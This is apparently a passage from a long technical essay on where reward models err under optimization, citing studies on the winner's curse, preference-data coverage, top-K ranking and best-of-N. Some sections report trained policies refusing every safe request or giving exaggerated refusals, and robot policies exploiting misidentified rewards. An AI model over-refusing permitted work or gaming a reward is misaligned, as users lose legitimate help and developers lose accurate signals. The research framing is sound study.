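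Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, came closer to controlling the gap. They damaged translations of varying quality in the same ways, for example by dropping a word or swapping two, and tested whether automatic measures scored the original above the damaged copy. Accuracy rose almost linearly with quality. But the true gap still varied because, as they acknowledge, the same damage can ruin a good translation, while a bad one is hard to make noticeably worse. This probably biases their result in favor of high quality, whereas the threshold plot is biased against it.

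*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) divided an AI judge's scores for 64 conversations into bands of fixed width and found that the judge agreed with participants' ratings better in the upper half of the range. This also runs against the usual claim, but with so few conversations it is only a hint. Together, these studies provide strong evidence that narrow ranges lower accuracy, but they leave open whether high quality lowers it further.

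### The highest scores are still too high

Constant noise may explain the fall in accuracy, but the highest scores would still be too high on average. Because of regression toward the mean, low scores are too low and high scores too high by the same amount, and optimization keeps only the high ones. The resulting overestimate of the chosen option is called the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in online experiments, where it grows with the noise and with the threshold for selection.

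*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that carries over to best-of-N. When quality and error are both normal, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

(1 − h²) · σ · κ(N),

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. In the constant-noise example h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. For N = 16, κ is 1.77, so the winner has an average score of 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25. For N = 1,000 the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate grows with N even though the noise never changes.

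A response with an inflated score can still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated quality from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. Among 16 responses, the truly best one has an average quality of 1.77. Choosing by score loses about 0.52 of that on average, while choosing at random loses all of it. A larger N does not make the choice worse here either. Gui and colleagues show that, with constant normal noise, expected quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of true quality among responses with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. That rate cannot be negative, but if the noise varies with quality or has heavy tails, expected quality can start to fall as the score rises.

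Because of the winner's curse, a reward model cannot be used to measure how much a policy has improved from being optimized against it. An apparent remedy is to score the results with a second reward model trained on separate data. Bai and colleagues tried this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimizing policies against one of the two. The two models' average scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimization gave higher average scores than the other.

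The second model can also score responses too high. Splitting the data removes errors that come from chance differences between the halves, but two models of the same kind, trained on the same kind of comparisons, can share systematic errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that such errors can produce arbitrarily large false gains even when the models are accurate, stable and calibrated on held-out data and a separate model does the evaluation. In their simulation of placing refugees in cities, no placement policy could beat random assignment, yet evaluation with a predictive model showed employment gains of around 60%. For a language model, it is safer to measure the gain by having people judge a fresh sample of the optimized policy's responses.

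## Why do comparison data say so little about the order of the best responses?

Very few random comparisons are between two of the best responses. Suppose researchers collect 100,000 comparisons, each between two random responses from a policy to the same prompt. Each response has a 1% chance of being among the best 1% for its prompt. Both responses are therefore in the top 1% in about 10 pairs, exactly one is in about 1,980, and neither is in the other 98,010. (The counts for the bottom 1% are the same.)

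Even the ten pairs in which both responses come from the top 1% give little information about the order of the best responses. If true quality in Bradley–Terry points follows a standard normal distribution, two random responses from the top 1% differ by only about 0.3 points. People would prefer the better one about 57% of the time, so roughly four of the ten labels would favor the worse response.

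The 1,980 mixed pairs mostly show that an excellent response beats an ordinary one. In principle, they could also rank excellent responses indirectly, by how often each beats ordinary ones. Suppose two excellent responses have qualities of 2.8 and 2.5. Against an average response, the first wins 94.3% of the time and the second 92.4%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,450 comparisons for each response, while comparing the two directly takes only about 180 comparisons in total.

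Preference datasets contain too few comparisons to estimate a score for each response separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out that they typically compare each response only once. Estimating scores for N items from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 2.4 million for 200,000 responses. A dataset that puts those responses in separate pairs has only 100,000. A reward model that treated every response as unrelated to the others could only sort them into winners and losers, so it could not rank the winners, which are half of all responses, against each other.

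Bradley–Terry training gives little weight to pairs of top responses because such pairs are rare in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this training minimizes the mismatch between predicted and actual preference probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. In the example above, a reward model that was perfect except for reversing the order of the whole top 1% would have an average loss less than 0.001 higher than the perfect model's loss of about 0.54. It would also agree with one or two fewer labels out of 100,000, and no ordinary test set could detect differences this small.

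### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. One comparison of two responses provides p(1−p) of information about the gap between them, where p is the probability that people prefer the first. This is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and about 0.007 when one leads by five points. Estimating a five-point gap therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero to the same precision. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

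But a reward model estimates every gap from the same set of features, such as how accurate or polite a response is. Its last step is usually a weighted sum of these features. For such a sum, Shen and colleagues measure how much a comparison tells us about the weights by multiplying p(1−p) by the squared difference in features (a matrix when there are several features). Comparing two responses with identical features therefore gives no information about the weights, even if people are evenly split between them.

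The table works this out for the simplest case, in which quality depends on a single feature with a weight of one.

| True gap | People prefer the better response | Information about this gap | Information about the feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Lopsided pairs are nearly useless for placing one response relative to another, but they can be very useful for learning a feature's weight, meaning how much it matters to the reward. The best pair for learning the weight is one where the better response wins 92% of the time. Even a pair with a five-point gap gives more than seven times as much information about the weight as two typical top responses, which are 0.3 points apart.

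Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, with gold reward models as the annotators. Their preferred method, which favors pairs with both large feature differences and uncertain outcomes, did better than choosing the pairs with predicted win probabilities closest to 50% or those with the largest predicted gap. They measured success partly by the gold score of the response that best-of-500 selected, so the advantage extends to the high-score region.

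### When shared features fail

A reward model can use features that excellent and ordinary responses share to rank two excellent responses, even if it has never seen such a pair. If factual accuracy matters as much among excellent responses as among ordinary ones, the model can learn its weight from the 98,010 ordinary pairs alone.

This stops working when excellent responses differ in other ways than ordinary ones do. Among ordinary answers to a programming question, people may choose mainly by whether the program runs. Excellent answers all run, so people choose between them by something else, such as how the program handles unusual inputs. The mixed pairs help only a little, because an excellent answer tends to beat an ordinary one in many respects. It runs, it handles unusual inputs, and it may also be longer and better organized. A reward model that scores answers only by length can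 still predict nearly every mixed pair correctly, but it will rank the longest of the excellent answers first.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential study of this kind of mistake. It used a known true reward to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements of simulated robots, trained reward models on those comparisons, and then trained policies on the learned rewards.

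| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which matches the true distance as long as the spoon is in front. Past the mouth, the signed distance turns negative and keeps falling, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, because high speed happened to be correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. Tien and colleagues concluded that their models seemed to distinguish basic success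 from failure but became inaccurate once optimization led to behavior outside the training data.

A shortage of comparisons between good movements was probably not the cause. A set of 324 movements contains exactly 52,326 pairs, so the researchers appear to have compared every movement with every other, including the best ones. The data lacked the kind of movements that the policies later discovered. The robots are therefore an example of bad behavior getting a high score, like the leaky model's fluent falsehood, and provide little evidence about confusing great responses with excellent ones.

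One variation of the experiment suggests that even comparisons between bad movements are valuable. When the simulated annotator skipped every pair in which both movements had a low true reward, test accuracy was no lower than with complete labels, but the resulting policies were far worse.

Unfamiliarity can also lower accuracy when quality stays roughly the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating only the texts to be summarized lowered it much less, to 70.3%. (Machine translation may have blurred some real differences between summaries, which would account for part of the drop.)

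They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few such changes, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, and its confidence fell to match only with many changes. A policy under optimization moves away from the training data gradually, so it will pass through the region where the reward model is overconfident.

### Coverage of the best response

Coverage is how well the training comparisons represent the responses on which the reward model will be used. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when coverage is poor. Of three responses, the first has a true quality of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, the scores that best fit the data put it infinitely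 far above the first. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response will then choose it. The other thousand comparisons don't correct the error, because none of them involve the third response.

A neural reward model wouldn't produce infinite scores, since training stops early and responses share features. The same researchers had already analyzed shared features in an earlier paper, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that true quality is a weighted sum of d known features and considered a cautious policy, which marks down responses that the data cover poorly. With n comparisons, and leaving out some constants, the policy's loss compared with always giving the best response is at most about

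√(d/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses, and v is a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data, which is a good choice. The matrix Σ is the average, over all comparisons, of the feature difference between the two responses multiplied by its own transpose, so it measures how much compared responses differ in each direction. The second factor is large if the best responses differ from typical ones in a direction along which compared responses rarely differ.

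Mixed pairs can satisfy the condition without any comparisons between two top responses, provided the features that make the best responses best vary separately somewhere in the data. If these features always vary together, as length and quality did in the programming example, Σ is close to zero in the direction that separates them, and the bound becomes useless.

The guarantee also requires a cautious policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons are added. The cautious policy needs good coverage only of the best responses, but the other policy needs good coverage of all of them, because any poorly covered response might receive the highest score by mistake. This agrees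 with what happened to the robots when the annotator skipped pairs of bad movements.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a related measure, connectivity, that researchers can calculate for real datasets. It is low when two candidate reward models could agree on nearly all the compared pairs and still disagree about the responses they will be used to score. In a simulation with 16 items, connectivity and accuracy both fell when the rejected responses were either nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Comparing only top responses would therefore be a mistake too, because no comparisons would link them to the rest.

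They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on responses from one of these, UltraFeedback. Models trained on the two datasets with the lowest connectivity to the test responses, both of which concentrate on safety, were 74% and 75% accurate. Models trained on the other two were 78% and 82% accurate. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and the dataset with the highest connectivity gave only the second-highest accuracy. They also calculated connectivity to the test responses as a whole. Repeating the calculation for only the best responses to each prompt would show more directly whether existing datasets can order them.

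### Finding the best few from noisy comparisons

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the aim is to find the best K of n items from noisy comparisons and the items have no features. *Spectral MLE* (2015) showed that the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the item ranked K and the next one, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. If the best items are closer together than the middling ones, the top of the ranking will take the most comparisons to get right.

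Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, warn that a method can have a low average error and still make large errors on the best items. They prove that two standard methods avoid this when the range of true scores is fixed and the pairs are random, because the errors then spread almost evenly over all items. This suggests that random comparisons need not measure the best items less accurately than the rest.

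But their result assumes far denser data than reward models get. In one simulation, they used about 100,000 comparisons to find the best 10 of 200 items, or about 1,000 comparisons per item. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the range of scores widens. For wide ranges, they propose a different measure of difficulty, which averages terms close to p(1−p) over all of an item's possible opponents. Opponents far below the top contribute almost nothing to this average. They suggest it may be necessary to screen out items with extreme scores before ranking the others.

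Putting the best K of n items in the right order is harder than finding them. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (Braverman, Mao and Peres, 2019) shows that it takes on the order of n² comparisons if researchers must choose all the pairs in advance, even when every comparison gives the correct answer. Only a direct comparison can separate two neighbors in the ranking, because every other item beats both or loses to both, and nobody knows beforehand which items will be neighbors at the top. Choosing the pairs in two rounds reduces the number of comparisons to the order of n√K + n^(4/3). For the best 10 of 1,000 items, that is roughly 13,000 instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. A preference dataset collected in one go needs the larger number, which is one argument for gathering new comparisons after a first reward model has picked out the likely best responses.

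### How much quality the comparisons can buy

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much any policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Researchers compare M pairs, which they must choose without knowing anything about quality, and a policy may then move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. Its average gain in true quality is at most

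σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K limits how far optimization can raise quality even with perfect knowledge. The part with M follows from a short argument:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality stays at the overall average and choosing it gains nothing.
3. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are on average at most 2pM.
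4. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) in expectation.

Under this limit, the required pM grows very quickly with the size of the gain. A gain of 3σ requires pM to be at least 45, a gain of 4σ about 1,500, and a gain of 5σ about 134,000. The limit also implies that a sensible amount of optimization is K close to log(pM). A smaller K leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one adds risk without increasing the achievable gain.

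The achievable gain depends heavily on which pairs are compared. To show that gains this large are possible, Aouad and colleagues compare every response in a small set with every other. With 100,000 error-free comparisons, this ranks 447 responses completely, and if all of them suit the prompt, the best is on average about 3σ better than a typical response. If the same 100,000 comparisons are between separate pairs, each response has only one win or loss. The policy can then do no better than to pick any winner, for an average gain of 0.56σ. Adding more separate pairs doesn't raise this figure.

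The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to test the predicted growth with M. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, and had the gold model label the pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

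For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so the returns to more data clearly diminish sharply. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the predicted curve (95.4% against 95.1%). The two shapes are hard to tell apart over this range when a and b are both free, but the predicted curve fitted significantly better for the two larger models. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

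The gold scores were not normally distributed either. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. This fits the suspicion that good responses lie closer together than bad ones, but four prompts judged by one gold model are little evidence.

More seriously, the proof cannot explain the gains in the experiment. The test prompts were new, so nobody had compared responses to them, and by the second step of the argument, choosing among those responses should gain nothing. The reward models improved on these prompts anyway, so they had learned features that carry over between prompts. Aouad and colleagues allow for this loosely by treating p as a measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts. The "responses" in their model are then better understood as recurring kinds of response. The measured curve shows how fast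 reward models learn to recognize the better kinds, which the proof does not describe.

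## Is a reward model really better at recognizing bad responses than good ones?

A shortage of comparisons cannot make a reward model better at recognizing bad responses than good ones, because random sampling compares the worst 1% of responses as rarely as the best 1%. The Bradley–Terry formula is also symmetric. If researchers reverse every label in a dataset of random comparisons and train a second reward model on the result, its scores are the first model's with the sign changed, so its best responses are the first model's worst. Therefore, if quality is distributed symmetrically around its average, any argument that random comparisons give little information about the order of the best responses applies equally to the worst.

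The usual claim also compares the easy task of telling bad responses from ordinary ones with the hard task of ranking excellent responses. A real difference in error between low and high rewards would require something other than the sampling to differ.

### Training data older than the policy

Developers usually collect comparisons before training the policy. Training then moves the policy towards higher scores, so it begins to write responses better than most in the data and seldom writes worse ones. A poor response from the new policy may resemble an average response in the data, where comparisons are plentiful, while its best responses lie at the edge of the data or beyond it.

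The final reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project that trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, learned from about 64,700 comparisons. In 63% of them, neither summary came from an optimized policy, and only 20% compared two summaries produced by best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The project collected new comparisons several times. A project that collected all its data before training a policy would have had no comparisons between optimized summaries.

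Anthropic has also used reward models to score responses worse than those in their training data. Bai and colleagues collected almost all their comparisons on responses from models with 52 billion parameters, but used the resulting reward models to train policies with as few as 13 million. Crowdworkers still judged that some policies more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter models had improved. Training was less stable for the small policies, probably because their responses were unfamiliar to the reward model. The reward model therefore remained useful on responses worse than those it was trained on, though a very weak policy can improve a lot from coarse distinctions alone.

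This asymmetry is real, but it depends on how the policy's responses compare with the training data. Reward models do worse on unfamiliar responses even when their quality is about the same as that of familiar ones. On the translated summaries that LeVine and colleagues tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy also rose, from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points. A developer who trained a reward model only on excellent responses and then used it to judge a weak policy should expect larger errors on the bad responses.

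### Whether bad responses look alike

Bad responses may share defects that a reward model can recognize on any prompt, such as insults, broken grammar or straying off topic. What makes a response excellent may depend much more on the prompt. If so, a reward model could learn to recognize bad responses from any set of prompts, but would have to learn to recognize excellent ones almost prompt by prompt.

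Reward models can recognize some defects in unfamiliar data. Bai and colleagues scored replies from an outside collection of conversations, where people had marked each AI reply as harmful or not. The harmful replies got significantly lower scores, even though they were probably quite unlike the training data.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, tests reward models on creative writing without the shared defects. Twenty language models wrote the pieces, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3. In each of the 1,800 pairs, the preferred text scored at least one point higher, and at least two of three annotators agreed that it was better. Four standard reward models chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing.

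Restriction of range doesn't easily explain this result. In the Chinese part of the benchmark, the median preferred text was rated 3 (suitable for publication) and the median rejected text 1 (correct but formulaic), yet the reward models averaged 53.1% on that part.

However, the benchmark's English texts were only loosely matched by length, since the lengths of the preferred texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected texts. The published results also give two reward models identical English figures in seven of eight genres, which is probably a copying mistake. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging 64.6% across both languages. (The 81.8% that the abstract gives for this group is the best model's result in English.) So the texts do contain differences that a model can detect. The standard reward models may have failed to detect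 them because excellence in writing is specific to the prompt, or because their training data contained little creative writing.

But many bad responses have no defect in common. A wrong solution to an equation can look like a right one. On RewardBench 2, the accuracy of the best reward model Malik and colleagues tested varied widely depending on what was wrong with the bad responses.

| What the reward model had to judge | Share of prompts on which it picked the good response |
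|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Following a precise instruction | 66.3% |

Judges differ in which defects they recognize most easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to judge the responses, did better on mathematics (89.8%) than on staying on topic (80.5%). How easy a defect is to recognize therefore depends partly on what the judge has learned.

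Prompted judges can show the opposite asymmetry. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The judges only accepted or rejected feedback, so a lenient threshold could produce the same figures even if they ranked the feedback well, as Iyengar found for verifiers of code.

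### Whether people can tell very good responses apart

A reward model can't learn distinctions that its raters fail to make. In the summarization project, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a human-written summary with one from a policy trained only to imitate people. They agreed only about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries from a single policy after reinforcement learning. But summaries from a single policy are also more alike, so the drop in agreement may not be due to quality alone.

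A third figure from the same project allows a fairer comparison. Researchers agreed 73% of the time (±4 points) when comparing two summaries from a single imitation-trained policy. The 65% figure also comes from pairs written by a single policy, so the drop from 73% to 65% might reflect the higher quality of the summaries. It might also reflect their closer similarity, since reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Many of their disagreements were therefore probably oversights rather than differences of taste, although people may also give way to one another when they discuss a case.

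Other studies mostly show that agreement depends on the gap between responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts agreed substantially more about three systems of clearly different quality than about six systems, several of which were close in quality. Neither study varied quality while holding the gap fixed.

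Peer review provides a larger but less direct test. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently judge 166 papers. The second committee accepted 51% of the papers that the first accepted, and rejected 82% of those that the first rejected. Each committee rejected about three quarters of all papers, so even random decisions would often have agreed on a rejection, and the higher figure for rejections does not show that the committees were better at judging bad papers. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, agreement was about one third for both acceptances and rejections.

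In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) then compared reviewers' scores for that year's papers with the papers' citation counts seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

Accepted papers span a narrower range of scores, though, which lowers the correlation between their scores and citations. If scores were normally distributed, decided acceptance by themselves, and predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The narrower range would then account for around 40% of the drop from 0.22 to 0.05. The remaining drop is slightly less than two standard errors. This is suggestive evidence that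 people judge good work less reliably, but citations are a debatable measure of quality.

When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) concludes that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary. This would also happen if reviewers' scores were equally noisy for all papers, so it doesn't show that the best papers are harder to judge.

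### Data that show only what to avoid

The way developers collect comparisons can also create an asymmetry. For its helpfulness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the better of two responses. For its harmlessness data, it asked them to provoke the language model into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and to pick the *more harmful* response. The conversation continued from whichever response they picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

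Beyond the first turn, the less harmful response was usually the milder of two replies in a conversation that was already going wrong. The data did not show what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like. Such a reply might explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the person out of it, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation".

A policy can get a very good harmlessness score much more simply, by replying "I can't answer that." It only needs to recognize that a request is harmful, which is probably easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers tracked their policy's scores on held-out prompts during training and compared them with the scores of responses in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range of the data, but its harmlessness scores ended in the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples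 to learn from.

Many policies from this stage of the project gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

The reward model may not have made a mistake here. If refusing is the least harmful reply, the model was right to give refusals the highest harmlessness scores, and more data of the same kind would not have changed that. The comparisons measured only part of what the researchers wanted. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so the balance of prompts must have mattered too. They planned to collect new data in which crowdworkers choose the best response, but no experiment in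 the paper isolates the effect of the missing examples.

OpenAI ended up with an even more evasive policy for nearly the opposite reason, because its data contained too few examples of one kind of bad response, needless refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate four responses to each of several thousand safe and unsafe requests. Only a third of the safe requests came with a bad example such as a needless refusal, so refusals were the right response three times as often as they were the wrong one.

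The reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added a refusal as an example of a poor response to every safe request, retrained, and got a policy that no longer refused everything. The first reward model had missed needless refusals even though they are one of the easiest defects to describe.

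### Kinds of badness that the data lack

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa.

These models did worse than a model that couldn't recognize harm, which would be right about half the time, because they had learned to prefer the more helpful response. A detailed, obliging answer to someone planning a robbery is the more helpful of two responses, so it gets the higher score. For the larger models, average accuracy on the two kinds of data rose steeply once the mixture included some of the missing kind, and then changed little. This suggests that a reward model may need only a modest number of examples to learn to recognize a new kind of bad response.

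Mu and colleagues also examined a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. For requests that a policy should refuse, they generated an ideal refusal, two poor refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The poor refusals had faults such as scolding the user or not following from the conversation. The reward model's scores did not separate the three kinds of response.

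It is unsurprising that the reward model failed to mark down the forbidden content, because annotators had ranked responses on helpfulness alone. But it also failed to score a short, polite refusal above a judgmental or illogical one, even though being judgmental or illogical is a fault by almost any standard. A policy trained against this reward model was still safer than the policy it started from. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data had taught the reward model to favor politeness.

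Reward models can also fail to recognize bad responses to ordinary questions. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons designed to check helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right on 86% of them but confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

The worst case was the false explanation of US presidential elections. It cited a government website, gave the total number of electors as 270 and put the number a candidate needs at 250 or more. (The true figures are 538 and 270.)

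One likely reason for the mistake is that this hand-written answer was unlike the training data. Another is that Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers may therefore often have mislabeled comparisons involving a fluent falsehood, and if so, training on more of these comparisons would have made the reward model worse.

Reward models therefore recognize bad responses well only when the training comparisons contain that kind of badness and the raters notice it. Replies that are off topic or openly abusive usually meet both conditions, while subtle falsehoods and needless refusals may not. The same conditions apply to excellent responses, which fail them more often, mainly because optimization keeps producing responses better than those in the data. Optimization can also produce new kinds of bad responses, as it did with the simulated robots, and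 a reward model's errors may be larger on these than on any good response.

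## Why do errors among the highest scores matter most under optimization?

The harm a reward model's error does depends on how often optimization selects the responses it affects. Best-of-N and KL-penalized training both select high-scoring responses far more often than the original policy writes them, so errors on those responses matter more. It is less certain that a real training run optimizes strongly enough for these errors to dominate.

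### How much weight each score receives

Best-of-N puts a weight of N·u^(N−1) on the response at score rank u. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives this weight by differentiating u^N, the probability that all N responses rank at or below u. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same weight earlier to study overoptimization.

The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% at N = 4 and 47% at N = 64. At N = 64, the chance that it comes from the bottom half is about one in 18 quintillion.

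KL-penalized training, at its optimum, multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β). The exponential arises because, at the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. This requires

score − β · log(new probability / starting probability)

to be the same for every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the calculus. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

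If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses receives 63% of the probability and the bottom tenth receives 0.008%. The KL divergence is 1.30, almost the same as for best-of-9, which takes 61% of its picks from the top tenth. The two methods give similar results because best-of-N is also an exponential weighting. Its density at score u is N·u^(N−1), which equals N·exp((N−1)·log u), so log u is the score and 1/(N−1) is β. When u is near 1, log u is very close to u − 1.

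The two methods can behave alike even when scores are not spread evenly, as is the case with real scores. Aouad and colleagues applied both weightings to the same pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score grew with the number of training comparisons in nearly the same way under both.

### Reversing the top tenth

Suppose a policy's responses have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a random response averages 0.5. A correct reward model ranks them by quality. A second model does the same but reverses the order of the best tenth, so a response it ranks at u, where u is above 0.9, has a true quality of 1.9 − u. The table shows the average true quality of the responses that best-of-N selects using each of these models and three other invented ones.

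| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | N = 4 | N = 25 | N = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.800 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 0.798 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.9 |
| Worst tenth reversed | 99% | 0.800 | 0.962 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Best tenth correct, the rest reversed | 19% | 0.446 | 0.902 | 0.984 | 1 |
| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 98% | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.520 | 0.01 |

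When the reward model ranks the best tenth of responses in reverse order, the quality of its picks peaks near N = 25 and then declines. Up to that point, extra draws mostly replace ordinary responses with ones from the best tenth, which improves quality however the model orders that tenth. At N = 25, 93% of picks come from the best tenth, and further draws mainly shift the pick towards the worst response in that tenth, which the model ranks highest. Reversing the worst tenth instead causes the same number of pairwise mistakes but never lowers average quality by more than 0.0003.

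Quality falls by only 0.026 from its peak, though, because the best tenth of responses differ by at most 0.1. The result in the last row is much worse. That model orders 98% of pairs correctly, but once N is large enough that the N samples regularly include a response from the worst 1%, the model selects that response.

Errors confined to the highest scores have little effect on best-of-N sampling until N is large enough that the sample is likely to include a response with one of those scores. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the quality of only the top share δ of scores can change the average result by at most N·δ times the range of possible quality. For the top 1% of scores, this limit is 4% of the range at N = 4 and reaches the full range at about N = 100.

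### A theorem about errors at the top

Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL-penalized training. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each response's score is a fixed function f of its true quality. They also assume that f only rearranges the scores, so the scores are spread evenly too. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. The KL divergence of the optimized policy depends on β and not on f.
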